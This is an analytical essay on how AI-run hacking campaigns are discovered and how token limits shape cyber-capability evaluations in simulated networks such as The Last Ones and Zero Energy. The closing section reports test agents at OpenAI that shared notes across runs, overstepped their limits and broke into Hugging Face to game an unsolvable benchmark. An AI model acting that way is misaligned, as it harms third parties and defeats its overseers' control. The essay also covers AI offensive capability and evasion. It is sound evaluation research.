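Four of the six campaigns came to light because someone left a directory open, which is a common way to learn about AI-run intrusions. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes another exposed server, whose operator used Claude Code in a campaign with more than 900 successful exploits. CloudSEK, a security company, based its whole account of a campaign against cryptocurrency firms on files and session transcripts in the operator's working directory.

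An agent can also cause the exposure itself. After its operator sent a command over the messaging app Telegram, Hermes Agent started a file server in the operator's home directory, which published the target lists, login keys and session logs. The operator had otherwise been fairly careful, emptying some folders after use and turning off logging in another tool.

This way of finding campaigns makes record-keeping look common and effective, whether or not it helps. Suppose 500 campaigns keep detailed records and 500 do not, and 10% of each group succeed, so the records make no difference. If researchers find 20% of the campaigns with records, because their files were exposed, but only 2% of the others, they will know of 100 campaigns with records and 10 without. Of the 11 known successful campaigns, 10 will have kept records.

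Researchers could notice the problem if they also counted the failures, since the success rate in this example is 10% in both groups. But failed intrusions are less likely to be reported, because they seldom prompt anyone to call for help and are less interesting to read about. Unit 42's account of the failed Hermes session is a welcome exception. Acronis calls the failure rate of AI agents "severely underreported".

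AI companies and incident responders find different campaigns, and each misses some. Anthropic can find operators who secure their servers well, but only if they use Claude. Incident responders see the damage inside a victim's network but usually see less of how the intruder organized the work. An operator who runs a model on a private, well-secured machine and is never caught by a victim will not appear in either group's data or anyone else's.

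Many of the investigators also have products to sell, which gives them an interest in making AI-run intrusions seem formidable. Hunt.io ends both of its accounts by inviting readers to book a demonstration, and Unit 42 lists the Palo Alto Networks products that protect against the attacks it describes. However, Hunt.io publicized SecFlow's false success, and Unit 42 reported an agent that broke into nothing. Hunt.io also published addresses and file fingerprints, which Anthropic did not do for GTG-1002. Others can use these to confirm that the servers and malicious programs existed, but not that saved records improved the results.

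Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the way of operating it had documented in GTG-1002's campaign had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, including state-linked spies, criminals and politically motivated hackers. Publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI now provide much of the software that GTG-1002 had to build. A French-speaking hacktivist, apparently working alone, used one of these frameworks to help attack European political organizations and got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

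This is good evidence that such methods are no longer confined to well-funded groups. It does not show how common they are, because a type of actor counts as using them even if only one member does, and Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse". The operating model also covers more than memory, and Anthropic doesn't say that every group using it saved its findings from one day to the next. None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, so they are weak evidence of how much a saved record would add to the abilities of the strongest models.

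## What limits do evaluators set, and what do agents solve when the limits are raised?

In recent cyber tests, evaluators have stopped runs after anywhere from 2 million to 100 million tokens, and the limit can greatly affect the results. On one collection of hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated length of task that the best models could complete from roughly two hours to 14 hours. On software tasks, agents have sometimes gained almost nothing from a higher limit, and until late 2025 the same seemed true of hacking.

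### The limits in use

UK AISI reports allowing 100 million tokens per run in its cyber ranges, but it deliberately kept to 2.5 million in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government bodies from several countries, which used two public collections of capture-the-flag tasks, Cybench and InterCode. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm.

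The table also includes three software tests for comparison. One is by METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI study, converted the other two tests' limits on turns and time into approximate numbers of tokens.

| Test | Tasks | Limit on one run |
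|---|---|---|
| Joint government test | Cybench and InterCode | 2.5 million tokens, then 5 million |
| UK AISI, experiment with Irregular | Hacking | 50 million tokens |
| Irregular, same experiment | Hacking | 1,000 turns |
| UK AISI, time-horizon study | Hacking | 2.5 million tokens |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 2 million tokens |
| UK AISI, cyber ranges | Simulated networks | 100 million tokens |
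| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 50 to 250 turns (about 0.5 to 16 million tokens); also $2 in the original paper |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Software | 10 minutes to 3.3 hours (about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens) |
| METR, February 2026 | Software | 8 or 16 million tokens, 32 million in a follow-up |

Limits in different units are hard to compare because one turn can use far more tokens than another. If an agent's average call processed 50,000 tokens, 50 million tokens would be enough for 1,000 calls, so UK AISI's limit and Irregular's may have been about equal.

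Some limits have risen quickly. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI raised its limit for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, from 100,000 tokens to a million.

### Why evaluators kept runs short

The most obvious reason for low limits is cost. UK AISI gives a model five runs at each of its 71 capture-the-flag tasks. It reports an average cost of about $10 a run with a limit of 50 million tokens, so testing one model would cost roughly $3,550 (71 × 5 × $10). A government institute can pay that, but a small research group might not be able to pay ten times that to compare ten models. The METR blogger joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, doesn't blame authors for keeping budgets low, but thinks that low budgets cause many published scores to understate what the models can do.

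A shared limit also makes scores comparable, since otherwise one model might beat another only because its testers gave it a larger budget. In a July review of ways to score agents, METR (2026) notes that evaluators sometimes set a low budget to keep a test from becoming too easy, because all the models would score near the top with a higher one.

Evaluators also had evidence that a higher token limit would help little. In the joint government test, a model that Seah and colleagues call Model E reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but it did hardly any better with a limit of 5 million. The other model, Model F, reached the limit in only 19% of its failed runs, mostly because it used a tool for giving up. Seah and colleagues conclude that Model E was using its tokens unproductively, and that returns for both models had begun to diminish before one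 million tokens.

Doubling a limit is a fairly weak test, because even models that benefit from long runs gain only a few percentage points per doubling. But the success curves were nearly flat below the limit, which makes the conclusion more convincing for these two models.

Newer models do better on the same benchmark when given a larger budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with both dollars and tokens spent, although the size of the effect varied a lot. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work, the runs that spent the most did not necessarily do best.

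### The experiment with 50 million tokens

UK AISI and Irregular tested models released before and during November 2025, each on part of its own private collection of tasks. UK AISI let the agents compact their history, and Irregular used a similar method. Without these methods, the agents might have been unable to use much of their token budget, because an agent can fill a 200,000-token context window, a common size at the time, after processing only about 10 million tokens.

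Success rates rose with the budget for both older and newer models, and more for the newer ones. UK AISI concludes that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of its tasks, which is about six tasks if the figure refers to the suite of 71.

The long runs were cheap. At UK AISI's limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular paid under $1 on average for easier challenges and up to $20 for medium and most hard ones. A few of the hardest approached $100. Such sums would hardly deter an intruder seeking a company's customer records.

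UK AISI cautions that the result comes only from cyber tasks and that the experiment cannot separate the harness's contribution from the model's. Newer models did gain more with the same type of harness, which suggests that the models themselves had improved at using long runs. UK AISI also notes that there were enough runs to show that success rises with budget, but too few to estimate the rates precisely. An agent that solved a task once, at 30 million tokens, might have solved it with far fewer on another try.

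A change in how companies trained models around that time may be part of the explanation, but the experiment did not test this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), published that November, describes the company's first model trained to keep working across several context windows through compaction.

McFadyen and colleagues later extended the comparison to ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. However, the threshold for improvement was low, at one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. With 71 tasks and five runs each, a model meets it if two more of its 355 runs succeed between 25 million and 50 million tokens. So the finding rules out a completely flat curve but not a very shallow one.

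The agents also got feedback that an intruder's agent would only sometimes get. The harness reported whether they had completed the task, so an agent with a wrong flag had reason to keep looking. An intruder's agent gets similar feedback when it tries a password, but often gets none when it collects documents.

### What each doubling buys

UK AISI found that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. If s₀ is the success rate at a budget B₀, and g is the gain per doubling, the success rate at a budget B is

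s(B) = s₀ + g × log₂(B / B₀)

As an illustration, UK AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over about 4.6 doublings of the budget, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the gain per doubling were constant, the model would succeed about 10% of the time at 4 million tokens, 16% at 8 million, 21% at 16 million and 27% at 32 million.

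Each doubling of the token budget adds 5.4 points, so the same gain takes more and more tokens. Going from 2 million to 4 million takes 2 million extra tokens per run, while going from 25 million to 50 million takes 25 million.

A likely reason for this pattern is that tasks vary widely in how much work they take. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. This minimum rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. If about as many tasks need 2 to 4 million tokens as need 16 to 32 million, each doubling of the limit brings about the same number of new tasks within reach.

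A larger budget can also help an agent succeed by letting it search longer or try more approaches. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues for distinguishing this from the fact that bigger tasks take more tokens, as a longer program takes more typing. A low limit hides both effects. Raising the limit to 200 million tokens does little for a task that simply takes 20 million, but an agent that is still searching might benefit from the extra tokens.

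The line cannot continue forever in either direction. UK AISI's illustrative figures would give a negative success rate below about 1 million tokens and would reach 100% only at about 410 billion. Long before that, the agent may have solved every task it can. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. UK AISI, by contrast, saw no plateau on its cyber ranges between 10 million and 100 million tokens, so where the line stops holding depends on the tasks and the models.

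Long runs can also become less efficient than fresh starts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) shows that results from repeated independent attempts improve with the logarithm of the computing spent, and that agents do no better than this after their first few compactions. On a shape-packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens into three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points, which on the usual chess scale means winning about 82% of comparisons. Ten short sessions did worse than three, presumably because each was too short to get far. Nobody has published the same comparison for hacking tasks, where a fresh start would lose everything the agent had learned about the network.

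A model that lacks an ability the task needs will fail at any budget. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

### Ten runs and their cost

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at one task. Three succeed, after 4, 6 and 8 million tokens. In two others, the agent gives up after 5 million. Two more would succeed at 20 and 45 million tokens if they could continue, and the last three would still be running at 50 million.

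An evaluator with a limit of 10 million tokens would see three successes, two failures and five censored runs, and would report a success rate of 30%. Without a limit, the rate could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the five censored runs would ever succeed, to 80%, if all of them would. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens turns two of the censored runs into successes and narrows the range to between 50% and 80%.

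Counting censored runs as failures correctly measures how often an agent succeeds within the limit, but is misleading as a measure of what the agent can do. Assuming that censored runs would have succeeded with a higher limit can also be wrong. Most of Model E's failed runs were censored, but few seem to have been close to success.

An evaluator with long runs can work out the results for any lower limit by checking which runs had succeeded by that point. Both *Beyond Success Rate* and Seah and colleagues did this. Short runs can't show what agents would solve under a higher limit. METR adds that the calculated results match those of real short runs only if the agent behaves the same way in long and short runs. An agent that knows it has little time may skip the careful survey it would otherwise start with.

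The same ten runs show how to calculate cost per success, a measure that Irregular proposed:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

The total includes the failed and censored runs. With tokens at an assumed $0.20 per million, so that a full run of 50 million costs $10, the results are:

| Limit per run | Successes | Censored runs | Total tokens | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
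| 4 million | 1 | 9 | 40 million | $8.00 |
| 8 million | 3 | 5 | 68 million | $4.53 |
| 20 million | 4 | 4 | 128 million | $6.40 |
| 50 million | 5 | 3 | 243 million | $9.72 |

At a very low token limit, almost every run ends before it can succeed, so the cost per success is high. Raising the limit lowers that cost at first. Beyond 8 million tokens, most of the extra money goes to runs that are stuck, and the cost per success rises again. UK AISI and Irregular found curves of this shape on their difficult tasks.

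UK AISI suggests that evaluators look for the minimum to learn as much as possible without overspending, but in this example the cheapest limit misses two of the five successes. The minimum is a good guide to what someone would pay if they had many similar targets and didn't care which ones they broke into, but a poor guide to whether an agent can break into one particular network. To get into that network, a spy might gladly pay $9.72 instead of $4.53, or a thousand times as much.

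The minimum changes as models improve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test on real software and hardware, found that successful runs cost substantially less with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. A limit that an evaluator chose because it was economical for last year's model may therefore be wrong for this year's.

### A time horizon measured with 2.5 million tokens

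UK AISI's time-horizon study measures how long a hacking task can be, in the time a skilled human would need, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. The tasks cover separate skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, without a large network to explore. Task lengths come from timing experts on more than a third of the tasks and from expert estimates for the rest. UK AISI then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

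In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

All these figures come from runs with at most 2.5 million tokens. AISI acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do, but accepts it because using the same limit for every model makes results comparable over time. Also, without this limit, the best models would solve so many of the tasks that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon, which requires the curve to fall below 80% somewhere.

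Even with the limit, the test was almost too easy. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once UK AISI removed the limit.

*More compute, more capability* later found that one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million. For the best models, it rose from roughly two hours to 14. The trend for models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the low limit, for instance, they would double every 2.9 months at the higher one. A low limit can therefore distort estimates of how fast models are improving, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

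The limit affects long tasks most. AISI finds that an agent typically uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task and thousands on a one-minute task. A limit of 2.5 million does not affect the short tasks but cuts off many of the long ones, which determine where the curve falls below 80%. Mythos Preview's results on the six longest tasks show large exceptions.

The 14-hour figure is longer than the longest task in the earlier study, so it is an extrapolation unless UK AISI has since added harder tasks. UK AISI obtained it with a statistical method that accounts for censored runs and keeps the curve from becoming extreme when a model solves nearly everything. This is a reasonable way to get an estimate from a test that has become too easy, but the result depends partly on the method, so the size of the change is much less certain than its direction.

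Lyptus Research estimates a time horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. This is not directly comparable with UK AISI's estimate because it is based on 50% success instead of 80%, which makes horizons longer, and on different tasks with a limit of 2 million tokens. Lyptus's doubling time since 2024 is 5.7 months, which is still fairly close to UK AISI's.

### Software tasks

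In February 2026, METR found that raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens per task barely changed its estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code on tasks that mostly involve software. METR had tried the higher limit because the success rate did not seem to have levelled off at 8 million. By contrast, on UK AISI's illustrative line for hacking, the same fourfold increase would have added about 11 percentage points to the success rate.

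McFadyen and colleagues saw something similar on public software tests. Raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro added 0.3 percentage points on average, and raising it from 7.3 million to 10 million on Terminal-Bench added 1.3. But UK AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two tests as the limit rose from 1 million to 10 million. So agents benefit from longer runs on software, but many get most of that benefit by the time they reach the larger limits already in use.

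One reason may be that agents stop before they use up their budget. When agents on SWE-Bench Pro got no feedback on their answers, 92% of runs ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer, and 8% because it ran out of tokens. METR describes a run in which Claude recognized at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. On another benchmark, joelbkr notes, some agents stopped after an average of two to four hours, although they had ten. Raising the limit can't help an agent that has judged its work finished. An agent searching for a flag has a better reason to continue, because the missing flag shows that the task is unfinished.

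METR also differs from UK AISI in trying to give models enough tokens for their success rate to level off. Its standard procedure, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, includes a check after the runs that the budget was sufficient. If the check works, raising the limit further should change little.

The February result concerns one model that is now a year old, and tasks that are now largely too easy for newer models. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Six months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities in AI research were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure. On MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to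 a billion tokens to make progress on work that would take an engineer weeks. The difference between hacking and software may therefore depend less on the field than on how long the tasks are and whether the agent can tell that it is still wrong.

### Reporting the limits

Readers often can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or the limit, because many reports don't state the limit. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including companies' system cards, research papers and leaderboards, for the five benchmarks in their study that were outside cybersecurity. Of the 61 sources, 42 gave no token limit, 47 no time limit, 57 no turn limit and 57 no cost limit. Some omissions may be harmless, since a test without a turn limit has none to report.

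Companies differ in the limits they report, even for the same test. For Terminal-Bench, Anthropic reported a limit of a million tokens per task when it released Mythos Preview, while Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't state any limits. UK AISI says some organizations now report the limits they set in cyber tests, but not consistently. It asks them to report token counts, turn limits, cost caps and time constraints.

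McFadyen and colleagues would go further and replace the single score with a curve of success against tokens used. If the curve is still rising where it ends, its last value is a lower bound on what the agent can achieve. The evaluator can draw the curve from finished runs, without any extra ones.

It would also help to report how many of the failed runs were censored. In the joint government test, both models succeeded in only about a tenth of their Cybench runs or fewer, and the scores alone didn't show that one usually ran out of tokens while the other usually gave up. Seah and colleagues could see from the censoring figures which model might need a larger budget, and the second test, at 5 million tokens, showed that it did not.

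## How far do agents get in the longest simulated networks?

The best agents now get all the way through the longest simulated networks. As of February 2026, no AI model had finished The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a small company. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a considerably harder network in all 12 of its runs, typically in about 15 hours. Such a run requires an agent to keep track of machines, passwords and failed attempts over many steps. But the network doesn't change during the run, and nobody interrupts the agent.

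### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from a first survey of the network to control of all of it. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs machinery in a factory or power plant. In both ranges the agent starts with access to the network, so breaking in from outside is not part of the test. AISI also left a weak route for the agent to find.

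An agent's score is the number of steps it completes, so an agent that gets halfway through The Last Ones scores 16. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the harness showed agents whether they had completed the whole task but not their partial progress. An agent therefore had to work out for itself whether a newly found password brought it closer to the goal, as an intruder would.

In other ways, the ranges are easier than a real network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a post from April 2026, notes that the ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools. An agent also is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company.

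AISI has published two estimates of how long The Last Ones would take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's study of seven models, estimates 14 hours, while the April post estimates 20 without explaining the increase. The 20-hour estimate is the right one for the range as a whole, but the study's calculations only make sense with 14. On either estimate, an expert would need two to three working days.

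An agent on The Last Ones also has to work from its own summaries many times. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run. In the main experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, which used nearly the same set-up as the range runs, the harness compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. If each summary leaves the agent with 10,000 tokens and each call adds 2,000, the agent makes 60 calls between compactions and processes about 4.2 million tokens. A run that used all 100 million tokens would then contain about two dozen compactions.

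### From two steps to all 32

The seven models in AISI's study came out between August 2024 and February 2026. At 10 million tokens per run, the average on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59%. A 59% gain would take Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to 15.6, close to the average of 16 that the April post gives for it at the higher limit. According to the study, an operator needs no particular technical skill to use the extra tokens.

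| Model | Token limit | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 100 million | 22 steps on average, finished 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | Finished 3 of 10 runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | Finished 6 of 10 runs |

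The best single run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimates that those steps would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. The remaining ten steps would take about 8 hours, an average of 48 minutes each, compared with about 16 minutes for each completed step. An unfinished run can therefore have much more work left than its step count suggests.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten. The three complete runs covered 32 steps each, while the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18, not much better than Opus 4.6. Some of those seven might have finished with more tokens, since AISI found that the model was still making progress at the token limit.

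A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model finished 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the first version. With so few runs, this is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions were equally good and finished nine of the 20 runs between them, the newer one would account for six or more of the nine about 18% of the time. A real improvement is more likely given the results on Cooling Tower, which the first version never finished and the newer one finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

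Even a real doubling in the share of runs finished could come from a small gain in reliability. If an agent had the same chance of completing each of the 32 steps, it would need a 96.3% chance per step to finish 30% of its runs, and 98.4% to finish 60%. But the steps are not equally hard. If they were, an agent that finished 30% of its runs would average about 18 steps, while Mythos Preview averaged 22. Its failures came later than equally hard steps would produce, which fits the evidence that the last steps are the hardest.

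### Why agents get stuck

A failed run in a range is hard to interpret because an agent can only attempt a step if it gets that far. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models in the seven-model study averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past three. These low scores may not mean that the models were bad at attacking industrial equipment. When the first version of Mythos Preview failed on the same range, it got stuck in the parts that involve ordinary office IT, so AISI warns that its failure doesn't show that it is weak on industrial systems.

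The same difficulty affects any conclusion about memory. The Decoder reports that AISI's tests of open-weight models (which anyone can download) can't show whether a model fails because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a plan through a long attack. An agent that stops after step 18 may not know how to do step 19, or it may have lost something at step 7 that it now needs.

On short hacking tasks, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, a longer simulated range, open models were about seven months behind, according to The Decoder. The larger gap on the range suggests that long attacks require something besides the hacking skill that short tasks measure, perhaps keeping track of state. This is weak evidence, because the range is a single test and the short tasks had a much lower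 token limit.

By the time of that comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the whole range, so The Last Ones was becoming too easy a test to tell the best models apart. AISI had predicted in April that networks without defences would soon stop being a useful test.

### Zero Energy

AISI's Zero Energy range simulates the IT network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the range is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit a route through a network where none was planted. Experts had reviewed the network's security design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed it.

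The work took five months. AISI expected the range to stay difficult for a good while, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it.

| Model | Successful runs | Median running time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Most headlines used that time, but the typical run took about three times as long. Some coverage also contrasted the five hours the model took to solve the test with the five months spent building it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this comparison doesn't show how fast a human attacker would be.

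Twelve successes out of 12 don't show that the model would always succeed, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all 12 attempts about 5% of the time. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain because, as AISI notes, it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI calls this original security research and had not previously seen models do it in its ranges. Such work depends on a good record of what has failed and why. An agent testing its own ideas for 15 hours has to know which ones it has already ruled out, whereas one following a known procedure can often tell what to do next from its latest result.

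The test had several features that made it easier than attacking a real company:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what the public versions would do.
- A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started as if an intruder already had a foothold.
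- The network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding.
- It was smaller than most corporate networks, and had no cloud systems or real users.

The small size also removed possible ways in, and the models had no internet access, which probably made their work harder. Thesis9 reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because a test that a model passes every time can't show how much more the model could do.

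The accidental access is the most serious of these problems for judging whether the models could have broken in from outside. In the next version, AISI plans to test breaking in and working inside the network separately, with one starting point outside and one inside. The access matters less for judging whether the models can sustain long work, because they still had to explore the network, find a route and carry out the attack without help, which presumably took most of the hours.

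In September 2026, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That finding and AISI's Zero Energy result can both be right, even though AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, because the word covers a wide range. Irregular tested attacks on real software and hardware, while AISI tested a whole network in which one weakness anywhere might be enough. GPT-6 Astra also started inside AISI's network, which will have helped. The Zero Energy result therefore does not show that GPT-6 Astra can break into anything that experts have secured.

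### Expert hours, running hours and calendar days

People often say these tests involve "days of work", which can mean three things. The 20 hours for The Last Ones measure skilled human work, as do AISI's and METR's time horizons. The 15.4 hours for Zero Energy are how long an agent ran. The third is a campaign's length in calendar days, including nights and weekends when nobody is working on it.

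None of these can be calculated from the others. The figures 20 and 15.4 come from different networks, so their ratio doesn't show whether the agent was faster than an expert. For The Last Ones, AISI plots progress against tokens rather than hours. An agent that does 20 hours of expert work in three hours has shown that it can do a long task, but it has only had to keep its records accurate for three hours.

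The median GPT-6 Astra run took about 42.5 hours. By comparison, each of GTG-1002's intrusions in September 2025 probably took roughly four to 36 hours of AI work.

But GTG-1002's work was spread over more days, because its operators went home in the evening. At eight hours a day, 42.6 hours of work would run into a second week, and much more can change in a real network in that time.

Suppose a company changes every password once every 90 days, each on its own date, and an intruder depends on three of them. The chance that at least one of the three changes is about 2% during a run of 15.4 hours, 6% over 42.6 hours, and 40% over a two-week campaign. The risk grows with the time the intruder's records have to stay correct, even if the amount of work is the same.

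Adding password changes to Zero Energy at a realistic rate would make little difference, because GPT-6.2 Astra would usually finish before a password changed.

### Are these ranges already enough?

The simulated runs already contain as many hours of AI work as a real intrusion, and the agents work through them while repeatedly replacing their own history with summaries. An agent that can continue from a summary should be able to continue from a file of notes. Giving it one takes little engineering, and intruders have done so with ordinary text files.

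Speed strengthens this argument, because an operator may never need to stop and resume an agent that can finish in 15 hours. Both Astra models cost roughly $10 to $11 per hour on Zero Energy, so running one continuously for two weeks would cost only about $3,500. GTG-1002's campaign paused at night because people had to approve each phase, and an operator who trusted the agent more could avoid most of these pauses. On this view, interruptions are a problem of older and less reliable agents, and designing tests around interruptions has little value.

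Capped runs may also be enough for an AI company to decide how dangerous a model is. Under OpenAI's rules, one way for a model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk, is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The definition has no condition on how long the attack takes or whether anything interrupts it. AISI says the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models as Critical. Accepting that rating shouldn't require a two-week test.

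This last argument is convincing, but only when a model succeeds, because success in a capped run is enough to show that the model can do serious harm quickly. A model that fails, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, might still get in over several weeks if an operator read its notes each morning and suggested something new.

The argument from summaries is weaker, because forgetting does little harm on these ranges. An agent on The Last Ones that forgets it has tried a password only wastes a few thousand tokens trying it again. In a defended network, the second attempt also gives someone another chance to notice. Suppose each failed login has a 2% chance of alerting a defender. An agent that makes 50 of them stays unnoticed 36% of the time, while one that keeps poor records and makes 100 stays unnoticed only 13% of the time. On The Last Ones, both agents could get the same score. Zero Energy's automated controls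 may have blocked some careless actions, but there was no team to investigate them. Both networks are also static, so an agent has no reason to doubt an old note, however many summaries it works from.

A faster agent can't avoid some of the waiting in a real intrusion. A spy following a negotiation has to wait for the emails to be written, and an intruder may have to wait for an employee to log in. Zero Energy has no employees. A 15-hour run in a static network is a fairly good model of a quick theft, but it covers only the beginning of a stay of several months.

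Staying in a network also depends on not being noticed, and the models have improved less at that. On Irregular's short, separate challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of the network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52% on evasion, against 51% for the older model. A range without defenders would show the improvement in network attacks but not that evasion has barely improved. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders because models may soon solve nearly all ranges of passive, vulnerable systems.

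RAND, a research organisation, also saw one AI model take advantage of progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target, which saved it time and money. A fresh range would have prevented this. RAND is concerned that companies that only partly repair the damage from one attack may make the next one easier. The case also shows that operational state can survive outside an agent's notes, in the changes an intruder makes to a system. Those changes can help the next intruder even if the two have never exchanged a file.

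## What happened in July 2026 when work outlived single test runs?

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, on one task and within its own budget, but about 1,200 agents shared notes that stayed readable after the runs that produced them had ended. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were looking for a way to pass the test, and nobody had asked them to break into Hugging Face. Their search lasted days, longer than some of the runs that contributed to it.

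### A two-hour test with budgets for several days

The test was ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets a known flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and must turn it into a working attack. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) stopped every run after two hours. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 tasks. Its successful runs took 55 minutes on average and its failed ones about 112, so the time limit probably cut off most of the failed runs.

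OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it gave agents a range of budgets, some far larger than its customers can get. From 7 July, it started tens of thousands of runs, many of which lasted several days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

Larger budgets gave agents that would have failed an unsolvable task and stopped after two hours several days to look for another way to pass. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% can't be solved in the intended way. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the shared notes if they had more tokens to reason with. Of the tasks the agents discussed there, 93% were among the 198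 unsolved ones, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other ((93 / 198) / (7 / 700)).

UK AISI's experiments measured how many more tasks agents solved when given higher limits. At OpenAI, a higher limit also changed what agents did with tasks they couldn't solve.

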